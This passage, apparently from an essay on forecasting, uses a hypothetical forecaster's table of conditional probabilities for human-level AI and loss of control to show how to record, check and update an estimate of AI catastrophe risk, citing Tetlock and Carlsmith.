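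Suppose Mia puts the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of people within some five-year period before 2100 at 2%. Her two main reasons are that human-level AI probably won't arrive before 2050, and that companies will keep control of their systems. She decides that a serious loss of control by 2035, with a precise definition, would undermine the second reason. Her record might contain these numbers:

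| What happens | Chance | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Contribution to her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI before 2050, and a serious loss of control by 2035 | 15% | 7% | 1.05% |
| Human-level AI before 2050, no serious loss of control | 25% | 2.2% | 0.55% |
| No human-level AI before 2050, but a serious loss of control by 2035 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
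| Total | 100% | | 2% |

The contributions add up to her estimate, so the numbers are consistent. If they had added up to 5%, she would have needed to revise her numbers before any news arrived. The table also accounts for a shared assumption, fast progress, which makes both early human-level AI and a loss of control more likely. A loss of control is therefore more likely if human-level AI comes early (15 in 40) than if it doesn't (10 in 60).

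A few years later, Mia sees new AI systems and concludes that there is an 80% chance of human-level AI before 2050. If nothing else has changed, her own numbers imply that her risk estimate should rise to 3.3%. Suppose she raises it only to 2.2%. She has moved about 15% of the way, less than Tetlock's hedgehogs moved. She can't say that timing was a minor reason or that she expected the news, because the record shows otherwise. She could say that new laws have made AI safer, but they would have to cut the risk by a third. She could also say that the evidence about timing was weak, but then she shouldn't have raised the chance to 80%.

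If a serious loss of control then occurs, her estimate should rise to 6.5%. That is nearly twice 3.3% and more than three times her original 2%, but she would still think a catastrophe was very unlikely.

Someone else should keep a copy of the record, since Mia may misremember her old numbers as closer to the truth than they were. She should also review the record at fixed times, such as every six months. If she looks at it only after alarming news, she may overlook small developments that matter when taken together.

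Mia shouldn't keep a bad estimate just because she wrote it down. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who, when pressed, puts the chance of a potato becoming president at one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later at one in 10⁴⁰. The second number is ten billion times the first, but the person has only thought again. People often invent very small probabilities on the spot like this, and it would be silly to defend the first answer for the sake of consistency. If Mia decides that 7% was naive, she should replace it and mark the change as a correction, separate from any change she makes because of events. Carlsmith couldn't separate corrections from responses to events in his own move from 5% to more than 10%, because in 2021 he hadn't written down what would change his mind.
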